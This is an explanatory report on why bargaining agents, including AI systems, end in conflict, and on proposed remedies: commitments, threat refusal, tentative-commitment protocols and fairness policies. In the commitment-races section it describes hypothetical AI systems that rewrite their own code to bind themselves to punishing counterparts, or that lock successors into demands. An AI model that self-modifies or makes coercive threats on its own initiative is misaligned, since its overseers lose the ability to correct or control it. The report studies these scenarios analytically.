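# Preventing conflict when agents make incompatible demands: surrogate goals, commitments and their incentive and credibility problems

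## How agents that could agree still end in conflict

In bargaining, agents such as people, firms, states or AI systems try to agree on how to divide something they all want. Each prefers a deal to no deal, but wants the deal to favour itself. Their demands are incompatible if they add up to more than there is to divide. If neither side then gives way, both get the conflict outcome, which is what each receives when they fail to agree and carry out their threats. Strikes, lawsuits and wars are examples.

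Game theorists, political scientists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have proposed ways to prevent such conflicts or make them less harmful. An agent can make a commitment that binds its later behaviour, refuse threats as a matter of policy, or sign a contract whose terms depend on what others sign. It can also adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what it really values. Or the agents can make a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how they bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. All these proposals rely on a few ideas from game theory.

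### Payoffs, equilibria and the Pareto frontier

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. A rational player here means one who picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the action's possible payoffs weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is.

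In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can Swerve or Dare. The first number in each cell below is the row driver's payoff, and the second is the column driver's.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Dare** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. If players don't choose at random, Chicken has two equilibria; one driver dares and the other swerves in each. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by daring.

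A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. Any move away from the crash is a Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible, and all such outcomes together make up the Pareto frontier. Here, every outcome except the crash is on the frontier. The drivers therefore agree that the crash is bad but disagree about the other outcomes, since each wants to be the one who dares. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several equilibria the players will end up in, and the definition of an equilibrium does not solve it.

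The Nash demand game has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Two players each name a share of 100 without seeing the other's figure. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get the conflict outcome of 0. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, because a player who faces a demand for 99, for example, can do no better than ask for 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand the full 100 and get nothing, since neither would gain by lowering only its own demand.

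### How two reasonable demands collide

Suppose now that each player can ask only for 60 or for 40.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

A thinks that B will ask for 40 with probability 0.7. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42 to A. Demanding 40 is worth 40 whatever B does, so A demands 60. B holds the same belief about A and also demands 60, so both get nothing. Either uneven split would have been better for both.

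If q is the probability that the other side asks for 40, demanding 60 has an expected payoff of 60q, so it is better than demanding 40 when q is above two thirds. If conflict leaves each player with d instead of 0 (with d below 40), the threshold becomes (40 − d)/(60 − d). A conflict that leaves each player with −40 raises the threshold to 0.8, and one that leaves each with 20 lowers it to one half. Making conflict less harmful therefore makes high demands more tempting, which is a difficulty for any proposal that works by reducing the harm from conflict.

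Neither player reasoned badly. Each put the chance of a clash at 0.3, and the clash happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) analyses such cases using subjective equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs about the others. The beliefs need not be accurate, so the pair of demands for 60 is a subjective equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. The paper calls this failure miscoordination, meaning that each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but together they do not form one. In the paper's example, a scheduling game, two AI assistants each hold out for their own principal's favourite time slot, and no meeting takes place.

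The players can still end in conflict even if each knows how the other is thinking. If A learns that B is about to demand 60, A should switch to 40, and if B foresees the switch, B should stay at 60. The same argument works with the roles reversed, so it doesn't settle who should give way. The only equilibrium that treats the two players alike is one in which both randomise, asking for 40 two thirds of the time and for 60 one third of the time. Both then demand 60 in one game out of nine, and each expects 40 on average, the same as it would get by always asking for 40.

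### Why rational parties fight

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem for decades. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when both sides know that war is costly. In his example, two parties dispute $100. They can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. In general, if A would win with probability p and war costs A and B the fractions a and b of the stakes, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Because war is costly, such settlements exist whenever the stakes are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Saying that a state went to war because it expected to gain therefore explains little. Baliga and Sjostrom likewise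 argue that the balance of power and contested territory cannot on their own explain a war, because they leave open why the parties did not settle.

Fearon finds three logically coherent explanations. In one, the sides have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer over the same $100, without knowing whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. B will settle for about $30 if the cost is $20 and for about $45 if it is $5. Offering $45 is safe and leaves A with $55. Offering $30 gives A $70 if B accepts, but leads to a war worth $30 to A if B refuses. If A puts the chance of the higher cost at 0.7, the $30 offer is worth $58 on average, so A makes it and runs a 30 per cent risk of war. Asking B would not help, because B would claim the lower cost even if its cost were high.

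In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the statement little weight because they knew that Russia had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Signals such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but partly because they bring war closer.

The second explanation, which does not depend on private information, is that the sides cannot commit themselves to a deal. Fearon's main case is preventive war. In a numerical example of his model, B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but A is growing stronger and B's chance will soon fall permanently to 0.2. The whole stake is worth 1 per period, each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, and war reduces B's payoff by 1. A can promise to make only moderate demands, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once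 it is strong. Fighting now is worth 4 to B. Peace is worth at most 1.9, even if A hands over everything in the first period, because A will leave B only 0.1 per period after that. B therefore attacks, although both sides would have preferred a binding promise of moderation from A.

The third explanation is that some stakes are indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can hold. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can pay each other, link issues or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is a kind of commitment problem rather than a separate cause. Clifton's example in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* shows why that is plausible. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site that neither will share, but the loser has no reason to concede unless something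 binds it to the result.

Clifton adds miscoordination to the list. Fearon's causes can produce war even when each side knows the other's strategy, apart from the private facts it depends on. Miscoordination happens when the sides don't know each other's strategies. In Chicken, for example, both drivers may dare because each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve. Fearon thought it "farfetched" that two states would fight if coordination were their only problem, but he had in mind a stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium and each hesitates only because it fears the other will. They can settle that by talking. In Chicken, the players prefer different equilibria, so each can use a conversation to announce that it will dare.

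### Threats, warnings and offers

In this report, "threat" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. An agent makes a threat when it says it will harm a target unless the target complies, and it would have no interest in doing the harm except to extract compliance. Carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. A warning, by contrast, describes what an agent would do anyway in its own interest, and an offer promises the other side something better than it would otherwise have had.

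A supplier who says "pay double or I burn down your warehouse" is making a threat. One who truthfully says "at this price I shall have to close the plant" is giving a warning, and one who says "pay a little more and I will deliver on Sunday" is making an offer. If a buyer is known to refuse to pay when threatened, the supplier has no reason to make a threat, but the plant will close whatever the buyer's policy on warnings. A true warning also needs no commitment to be credible, whereas the target of a threat can reasonably doubt that the supplier would burn down the warehouse after the buyer has already refused to pay.

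Whether an act counts as a threat depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people can dispute that. If a neighbour who has been helping for free refuses to continue unless paid, some people may see a threat and others the withdrawal of a gift.

### Whether greater intelligence is enough

Very capable agents may be able to overcome some of these causes of conflict. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems could let a counterpart inspect copies of them, or could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. These methods would ease the problems of private information and commitment, though perhaps not early on, when systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects Fearon's two main causes to be especially strong between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities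 are hard to measure and may grow abruptly. He also expects few focal points, meaning salient features such as borders and cities that each side expects the other to respect.

Intelligence helps an agent find the efficient deals, known as the Pareto frontier, but choosing among them is a separate problem, because two agents that both see the whole frontier can still want different points on it. Better tools for commitment may even add to the deals they must choose among. Clifton cites a theorem that, when there is no private information and players can make conditional commitments and randomise together, every efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that good equilibria exist but doesn't determine which one the players will choose.

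An agent also cannot safely wait to see the other's demand and then adapt to it. If an agent is known to back down when faced with a high demand, the other has a reason to make one. Each therefore has a reason to fix its demand regardless of the other's, and perhaps to do so quickly, which can lead to a "commitment race". The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

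The opposing view is that capable agents would foresee this. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that nothing forces agents to commit before they have thought the matter through. Any clever agent would also notice that an even split is compatible with the demands of more counterparts than a greedy one is. These are good reasons to expect conflict to be rarer among capable agents, but they don't rule it out. More time to think prevents careless commitments, but two patient agents can still start from different beliefs about each other. They may also disagree about what counts as an even split if they value the prize differently or differ in strength.

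### Two tests for a proposal

A remedy for this kind of conflict can work only if each agent wants to adopt it and keep to it, and the other side can believe that the agent will do so.

Even a simple remedy for the game above can be hard to put into practice. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets 60 and who gets 40 whenever both players demand 60. Each then gets 50 on average from such a clash instead of 0, so both will demand 60 every time. An agent that put the chance of the other side yielding at 0.7 expected 42 without the coin, so it should welcome the toss. An agent that put the chance at 0.9 expected 54, so it will refuse the toss if it thinks the other side will go on yielding without it. The same is true of any agent that puts the chance above five sixths. Even if both accept, the loser of the toss may be tempted to go back to demanding 60, so an agent that intends to honour the result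 still has to give the other side some reason to believe that before the toss.

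## Committing first to a demand

If each player can demand only 60 or 40, the best reply to a demand of 60 is to demand 40. A player who can make a demand of 60 final, and show this before the other player chooses, therefore gets 60. Schelling (1956) explained many bargaining tactics this way in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

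### Winning by giving up options

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say he won't go higher, but the seller knows he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse it, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

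Negotiators have less artificial ways to commit to a demand. Union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks, so that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less than they had promised. A government may negotiate under a law that fixes its terms, when the legislature won't meet again in time to change them. In both cases, having less freedom to concede strengthens the negotiator's position.

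The tactic works only if the other side learns of the commitment and understands it before choosing. A driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window gains nothing if the other driver can't see it. Schelling noticed that ignorance can therefore be an advantage. A bargainer who is known to be unable to receive messages is hard to deter, because the other side can't tell them about a commitment of its own.

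If only one side can commit, the deal is lopsided but there is no conflict. Conflict becomes possible when both can commit. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says the words first wins. When they bargain by letter, and the oath binds from the moment of signing, both may sign before either letter arrives. If the buyer has sworn to pay at most $16,000 and the seller to take at least $19,000, there is no sale, although both wanted one. Similarly, two players in the 60–40 game who commit without seeing each other's choice face the same problem as they did without commitment, except that neither can retreat after a clash.

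### Why both may take the risk

Rational players can foresee such a clash, so one might expect them to ask for less. Two game-theoretic models show why they may not.

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Crawford assumed that bargainers don't know how hard it will be to back down when they make their demands. A politician who makes a public demand, for example, can't be sure how angry voters will be if she drops it. Both bargainers state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered. If both stick to their demands, they get nothing.

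Suppose the players are dividing 100. Each has a 0.3 probability of finding that it cannot back down, and otherwise can do so without penalty. If both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the remainder equally. (Crawford's version is slightly different because it fixes a compromise for this case in advance.) The table shows what A gets if it asks for 65 when B asks for 50 and when B also asks for 65.

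| After the clash | Probability | A's payoff if B asked for 50 | A's payoff if B asked for 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is stuck | 0.21 | 65 | 65 |
| Only B is stuck | 0.21 | 50 | 35 |
| Neither is stuck | 0.49 | 57.5 | 50 |
| Both are stuck | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **52.3** | **45.5** |

If both players had planned to ask for 50, A would gain by asking for 65 instead, because it would get 52.3 on average rather than 50. B can reason in the same way. Once both ask for 65, each gets 45.5 on average, which is worse than an even split, but neither gains by retreating alone, because a player who asked for 35 to avoid the clash would get only 35. Asking for more than 65 doesn't help either, if the other side then refuses to back down. Both asking for 65 is therefore an equilibrium, with a 9 per cent chance of conflict.

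More generally, if q is the probability of being stuck, this version of the game has an equilibrium in which each player demands a fraction (1 + q)/2 of the total and conflict has probability q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict. When q is 0.9, an even split is also an equilibrium, because incompatible demands would usually end in conflict. But both players demanding 95 is still an equilibrium, and it ends in conflict 81 per cent of the time. A player facing a demand for 95 would get only 5 by giving in beforehand, but gets 9.5 on average by demanding 95 too.

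Crawford's players have private information about their own costs, and private information is one of Fearon's causes of war. Ellingsen and Miettinen removed this private information in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, each negotiator pays a small fee to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with a fixed probability q regardless of how much the negotiator demands. If q is less than 1, repeatedly discarding strategies that are worse whatever the other player does leaves only one outcome, in which both try to commit to taking everything and conflict occurs with probability q².

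Suppose that an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q = 0.8 and that the players split 100 evenly when neither is bound. If B stays flexible, A gets 50 by also staying flexible, and 90 on average by trying to commit to the whole 100. If B tries to commit to the whole 100, A gets 10 on average by staying flexible and 18 by trying to commit too. Trying to commit is better in both cases if the fee is small. Both players therefore try, end in conflict 64 per cent of the time, and get 18 each on average instead of 50.

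A perfectly reliable device can produce better outcomes. If commitments never fail and B has committed to demanding everything, A gets nothing whether or not it commits, so it may as well stay flexible and avoid the fee. Two of the three outcomes that survive are then peaceful, with one side taking the whole surplus, while the third has a high probability of conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the 2008 result also assumes negotiators can attempt commitments only before the negotiation begins.

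Having more parties can make matters worse, depending on how they decide. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can each declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. If a deal needs everyone's consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only when the group is small enough and commitments are reliable enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because the others can form a winning coalition without a member who demands too much.

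These results depend heavily on what holds a player to a commitment. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarizes work by Muthoo and others as finding that when players know the costs of backing down and can choose to pay them, the outcome is efficient and commitment typically affects only who gets how much. Demanding too much can backfire in this setting. If backing down would cost B 20, a demand for 75 out of 100 leaves B with 5 after paying that cost, so B gives in. A demand for 85 would leave B 5 worse off than no deal, so B holds out.

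### What people do with the power to commit

Chlaß and Miettinen also ran an experiment to see whether people use commitments as aggressively as the theory predicts. Pairs of participants divided 12 euros. The proposer suggested a split, which the responder could accept or reject. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, neither could commit. In another, the responder could commit to a minimum share, and in a third, both could do so at the same time. The commitments always held, and both players saw them before the proposer made an offer.

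Purely self-interested responders who could commit should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros it could get anyway, but most committed to demanding about half. When proposers could commit too, responders stayed even closer to an even split. Proposers also committed to half, although in theory they had nothing to gain by committing. In late rounds, almost every pair in both commitment versions reached a deal, while pairs without commitments still failed to agree fairly often. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern.

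This is good evidence that the ability to commit doesn't always lead people into conflict. But the participants were dividing a small sum of money with an obvious even split, and their commitments couldn't fail. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a risk of conflict is unavoidable only when commitments can fail. In a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders did not adjust their own commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to, according to Chlaß and Miettinen.

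### The commitment races argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave the worry its best-known form in an online essay, *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to be worse, even if the other side made the threat to get them to give in. He also calls them "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in.

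Committing early is therefore an advantage among such agents, because the one whose commitment the other discovers in time gets the better deal. The fear of looking weak normally limits this advantage by making agents reluctant to give in, since someone who hands over their lunch money once can expect to be asked again. Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough or when reputation matters little.

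Other agents can reason the same way. An agent that keeps studying its counterparts may discover that one of them has already committed, and its best move would then be to yield. Each agent can avoid this by committing before it learns whether the others have. An agent that commits years after a counterpart is just as hard to deter if it didn't know the counterpart's choice when it committed.

Each agent gains by committing early, so the agents commit before they understand the situation, even though all of them would do better if everyone waited and learned more. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems briefly study game theory and then each modify themselves to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known formulas for a fair division. The Nash solution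 maximises the product of the players' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain it could have got.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but not always. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units of something, and that B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, and they fight because each thinks its own demand is fair and the other is bullying it.

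One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so there is no reason to expect them among AI systems. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might be able to bind itself simply by changing its own code, which people can't do. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he is unsure how big the problem is. The argument also depends on agents yielding to whoever commits first, since committing early would otherwise bring no advantage.

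### Yielding only to earlier commitments

A could avoid conflict by adopting the policy "I demand 60 unless you have already made an incompatible commitment" instead of demanding 60 unconditionally. If B has already committed to 60, A settles for 40.

But if B learns of this policy before choosing, it can commit to 90 before A commits, and A's rule will then require A to accept 10. The exception helps A avoid clashes, but it also rewards B for making the kind of demand that causes them.

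Whether A does better with an unconditional demand depends on s, the probability that B is committed to 60 whatever A does. Otherwise, B learns A's policy and makes the best reply to it. An unconditional demand for 60 gets A nothing in the first case and 60 in the second, so it is worth 60(1 − s). If A's exception covers only demands of up to 60, the conditional policy gets A 40 in both cases, because an adaptable B will also commit to 60. Being unconditional is then better whenever s is below one third, the same gamble A faced in the original game. If the exception has no limit and an adaptable B would ask for 90, the conditional policy is worth only 10(1 − s) + 40s, and being unconditional is better whenever s is below five ninths. If B reasons the same way about A, both may end up making unconditional demands.

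A could narrow the exception and yield only to agents that committed without knowing that A would yield to them. Then nobody seems to gain by exploiting A's policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* put the chance that the problem was solvable at 75 per cent, but three days later its author described this exception as a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. If enough agents adopt the exception, those that commit before learning about it win, so ignorance is again an advantage.

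Agents that can read each other's programs can write more elaborate conditions, as in the program games discussed later, but they would still have to decide which demands to yield to.

### Whether there is any hurry

The same essay had argued that capable agents have no real need to rush their commitments, because they face only two deadlines. An agent must commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, for example by simulating the other agent in detail, and before its own reasoning grows so long that others can no longer simulate it and see what it has decided.

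This is a good answer if the danger is running out of time, but it is less convincing against Kokotajlo's argument that the danger comes from learning about the other side. An agent can't choose a sensible demand without thinking about what others are likely to do, and if it predicts them too well, it may discover their commitments. The essay acknowledges that an agent might imagine its counterpart accurately by accident, and so expose itself to the other's threats.

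The essay also proposes a way to make a clash less damaging. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie and to destroying anything the other takes beyond 49 per cent. Each also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If x is what each has left, then x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x), so x is 47. Each side therefore loses 3 points compared with an even split, instead of losing everything. The additional penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30, and would still keep 49 if it was wrong.

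The same rule leaves each side with 20 instead of 0 if both demand 60, but this also makes 60 a more attractive demand, as the earlier calculation for a conflict worth 20 showed. The two sides' rules for punishing each other must also be compatible, even though each side has to choose its rule before they can compare them.

### Updateless agents

Another reply is that agents shouldn't yield to a commitment merely because they have learned about it. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, the beliefs it had before it learned the facts of the case, and follows that policy whatever it learns. When it discovers that B has committed to 60, it considers what policy it would have wanted in advance, given that B may have chosen its demand by predicting that policy. If that policy is to refuse, the agent refuses, even though accepting 40 would now be better. The agent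 doesn't need to rush, because it can work out the right commitment later and act as though it had made it at the start.

Soto (2024) objects in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the answer depends on the prior. A should be stubborn if it started out believing that most agents would predict its policy and adapt to it, and should yield if it believed that most would be committed regardless. In the numbers above, the relevant value of s is the one in A's prior. If A and B both start with s at 0.2, each expects 48 from refusing to yield and 40 from yielding, so both refuse and get nothing. An ordinary agent would yield on learning that its counterpart was stubborn, but an updateless one would still refuse, because ignoring such news protects it from exploitation.

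An agent that fixes its prior too soon may be stuck with foolish beliefs. If it learns more about the world first, it might learn that others have already committed, and build the expectation of having to yield into its prior. Kokotajlo similarly compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so agents would race to become updateless.

Updatelessness could still work well among agents that start from similar beliefs and know this about each other. Some researchers expect very capable agents to converge on such beliefs. Soto sees no strong reason to assume this, since a young AI system that believes others are simulating and adapting to it has a reason to be stubborn.

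### Tentative commitments

A third idea is to give agents time to take a commitment back. The Boomerang protocol does this through a shared platform that enforces commitments and records when each was published. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, say a minute. Before the period ends, the agent submits its final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in a scrambled form that fixes the decision without revealing it. An agent may make its decision depend on that of an agent that published earlier, but normally not on that of one that published later.

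Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. A crash is worth −100 to each, swerving is worth −20, and daring while the other swerves is worth 10. Alice publishes a commitment to dare, and a second later Bob, who hasn't yet seen hers, does the same. Without the protocol they would crash, but it lets Bob submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". He then gets −20 instead of −100 if she keeps her commitment, and still gets 10 if she withdraws it. In this game, the conditional decision is therefore never worse for Bob than keeping his commitment regardless of what Alice does. Alice can expect him to choose it, so she can safely keep her commitment.

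The delay also gives the agents time to notice that their commitments clash, which may not be obvious in a complicated negotiation, and to look for a better option. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, if he permits it. He could offer to stop his car, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if she gives up her commitment to dare. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

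Agents still race to publish first, since this decides who has to swerve, but the losers now crash only if they choose to. Bob might choose to if he wanted a reputation for ruthlessness in later games. He would also do better in this game if he could convince Alice that he would dare regardless, because she would then withdraw. The protocol is meant to prevent this by letting anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Alice could cancel Bob's if he showed her his decision. Bob could get round this rule by announcing his decision publicly and paying a trusted intermediary to submit it, or he could commit somewhere else. The protocol works only if agents find it easier or more convincing to commit on the platform than off it, and those already good at committing quickly have the least reason to join.

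## Refusing threats and unfair offers

An agent that yields to whoever commits first gives others a reason to commit first. It could instead decide in advance which demands it will refuse to reward. For example, it could refuse every threat, whatever the consequences, or reject unfair offers just often enough that nobody gains by making them.

### Never giving in

Suppose a supplier can threaten to burn down a buyer's warehouse unless the buyer pays an extra 30. The fire would cost the buyer 50 and the supplier 10. If the supplier thinks the buyer will pay with probability p, and would carry out the threat if the buyer refused, its expected gain from threatening is 30p − 10(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one quarter. A supplier that is sure the buyer will refuse expects to lose 10 by threatening, so it makes no threat, and a policy of refusing costs the buyer nothing.

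In a remark quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it can always copy what a rock does. He says the agent gains from being able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish agents that reason in a particular way.

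The threatener may also be unresponsive to the other side's policy. A supplier who doesn't believe the buyer will refuse, or who committed to the threat before learning of the policy, will go ahead, and the buyer then loses 50 by refusing when paying would have cost 30. Suppose a fraction f of suppliers will make the threat whatever the buyer's policy, and the rest will make it only if they expect to profit from it. Refusing every time costs the buyer 50f on average. Paying every time costs 30, because then every supplier makes the threat. Refusing is therefore better if f is below 0.6. A buyer who paid only the suppliers who would threaten regardless would lose even less, but the others would then have a reason to do the same.

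The buyer could also give in some of the time. If it pays with probability just under one quarter, a supplier still gains nothing by making the threat, and the buyer's average loss to a stubborn supplier falls from 50 to about 45. The buyer can give in more often when carrying out the threat would cost the supplier more. If the fire cost the supplier 270, the buyer could pay almost nine times out of ten without making the threat profitable, and would lose about 32 on average. But this requires a good estimate of the supplier's costs, which the supplier has reason to understate. Without one, refusing every time is the only policy certain not to reward the threat. Refusing does not limit the damage when a threat is carried out, which is what surrogate goals are meant to do.

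### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent that refuses all threats but accepts reasonable offers must be able to tell them apart. *Extortion and trade negotiations* shows that this is hard because the distinction depends on what counts as the default outcome. In its model, an extorter can either let the default happen or make a threat, after which the victim surrenders or resists. This is extortion only if surrendering is worse for the victim than the default and carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than the default.

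Suppose a contract to deliver parts at 100 is about to expire. The supplier asks for 120 and says it will otherwise stop delivering, although stopping would hurt it too. This is extortion if the default is renewal at 100, but if the default is that the contract ends, the supplier is offering a deal that may well be better for the buyer than nothing. The payoffs are the same either way, so an agent can't tell from them whether it faces extortion or an offer.

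Lawyers face the same problem when deciding which threats are unlawful. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) proposes that threatening a lawful act is coercive only if the threat is "contrived", meaning that the threatener would not have done the act if it had been unable to threaten it. The supplier's threat to stop delivering is contrived if it would have renewed at 100 had it been unable to ask for more. This test depends on what the supplier would have done rather than on what is normal, but often only the supplier knows what it would have done.

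In bargaining, the test would also count much ordinary firmness as a threat. A player who demands 60 out of 100, but would rather have 40 than nothing, turns down 40 only to get more. Similarly, a buyer who refuses to pay more than 100 for parts worth 150 to it does so only to get a better price. If two agents apply the test this strictly and refuse all threats, each will treat the other's firmness as a threat, and they may never agree on anything.

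One way to avoid this is to agree on a baseline in advance. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, describes a definition drafted at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. It assumes the agent already has some idea of a fair outcome. The agent should do worse than that outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, it should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too. This rules out paying a blackmailer, who would gain from the payment while the victim lost. But the definition needs a single equilibrium as the baseline, and games such as Chicken have more than one.

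### Making unfair offers unprofitable

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If one agent insists on defecting in one round while the other always cooperates, it gets 14 and the other gets 9. Both do better than if they always defected, but other agents would offer nothing better to an agent known to accept this deal, so it should refuse.

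Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that a fair result is 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself. If the first agent accepts that split, it rewards others for self-serving ideas of fairness. But it could safely accept a deal that gave it 10 and the other agent 11. Both would get more than 8, and the other agent would still get less than the 12 it would get under the deal the first agent considers fair.

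Each agent can therefore prepare a list of fallback deals, starting with the one it thinks is fair. Each later deal gives the agent less, and the other side a little less too. Unless their ideas of fairness are far apart, the two lists should meet at a deal both prefer to conflict. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must account for the other side's alternatives. Selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize them if they can buy the other half elsewhere at the same price.

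*Cooperative Oracles*, a later essay, formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. *Ultimatum game* (2016), a reference page by Yudkowsky, applies it to a game in which intermediate deals aren't available. A proposer offers a split of 10 units, and a responder can either accept it or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If it rejects everything below 5, it gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks the responder's fair share is 4.99. If it accepts everything, proposers will offer it very little. Instead, it can accept unfair offers with a probability low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

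If the proposer keeps 6, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, slightly less than from an even split. In general, if the proposer keeps k, where k is more than 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/k. This probability should fall further below 5/k as k increases, so that the proposer gets less on average the more it tries to keep. The table compares this policy with the acceptance rates that *Ultimatum game* gives for human responders.

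| Offer to responder | Policy accepts (at most) | Responder's average under policy | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 20% | 1.80 |

People also made unfair offers unprofitable, but they rejected offers of 3 or less far more often than they needed to. *Ultimatum game* suggests a reason. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer 4.90 on average, but a few "doves" accept it with probability 0.9, which gives the proposer 6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer does better by offering 3 than by offering 5. The other responders then have to reject more often to make up for the doves.

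### The price of honest disagreement

The responder can't tell an honest proposer from a greedy one, so the policy treats them the same. If the proposer sincerely thinks that 6 is its fair share, perhaps because it did more of the work, about one deal in six still fails, which loses an average of 1.67 of the 10 units. On average, the proposer gets about 5 instead of the 6 it would get if the responder always accepted, and the responder gets 3.33 instead of 4.

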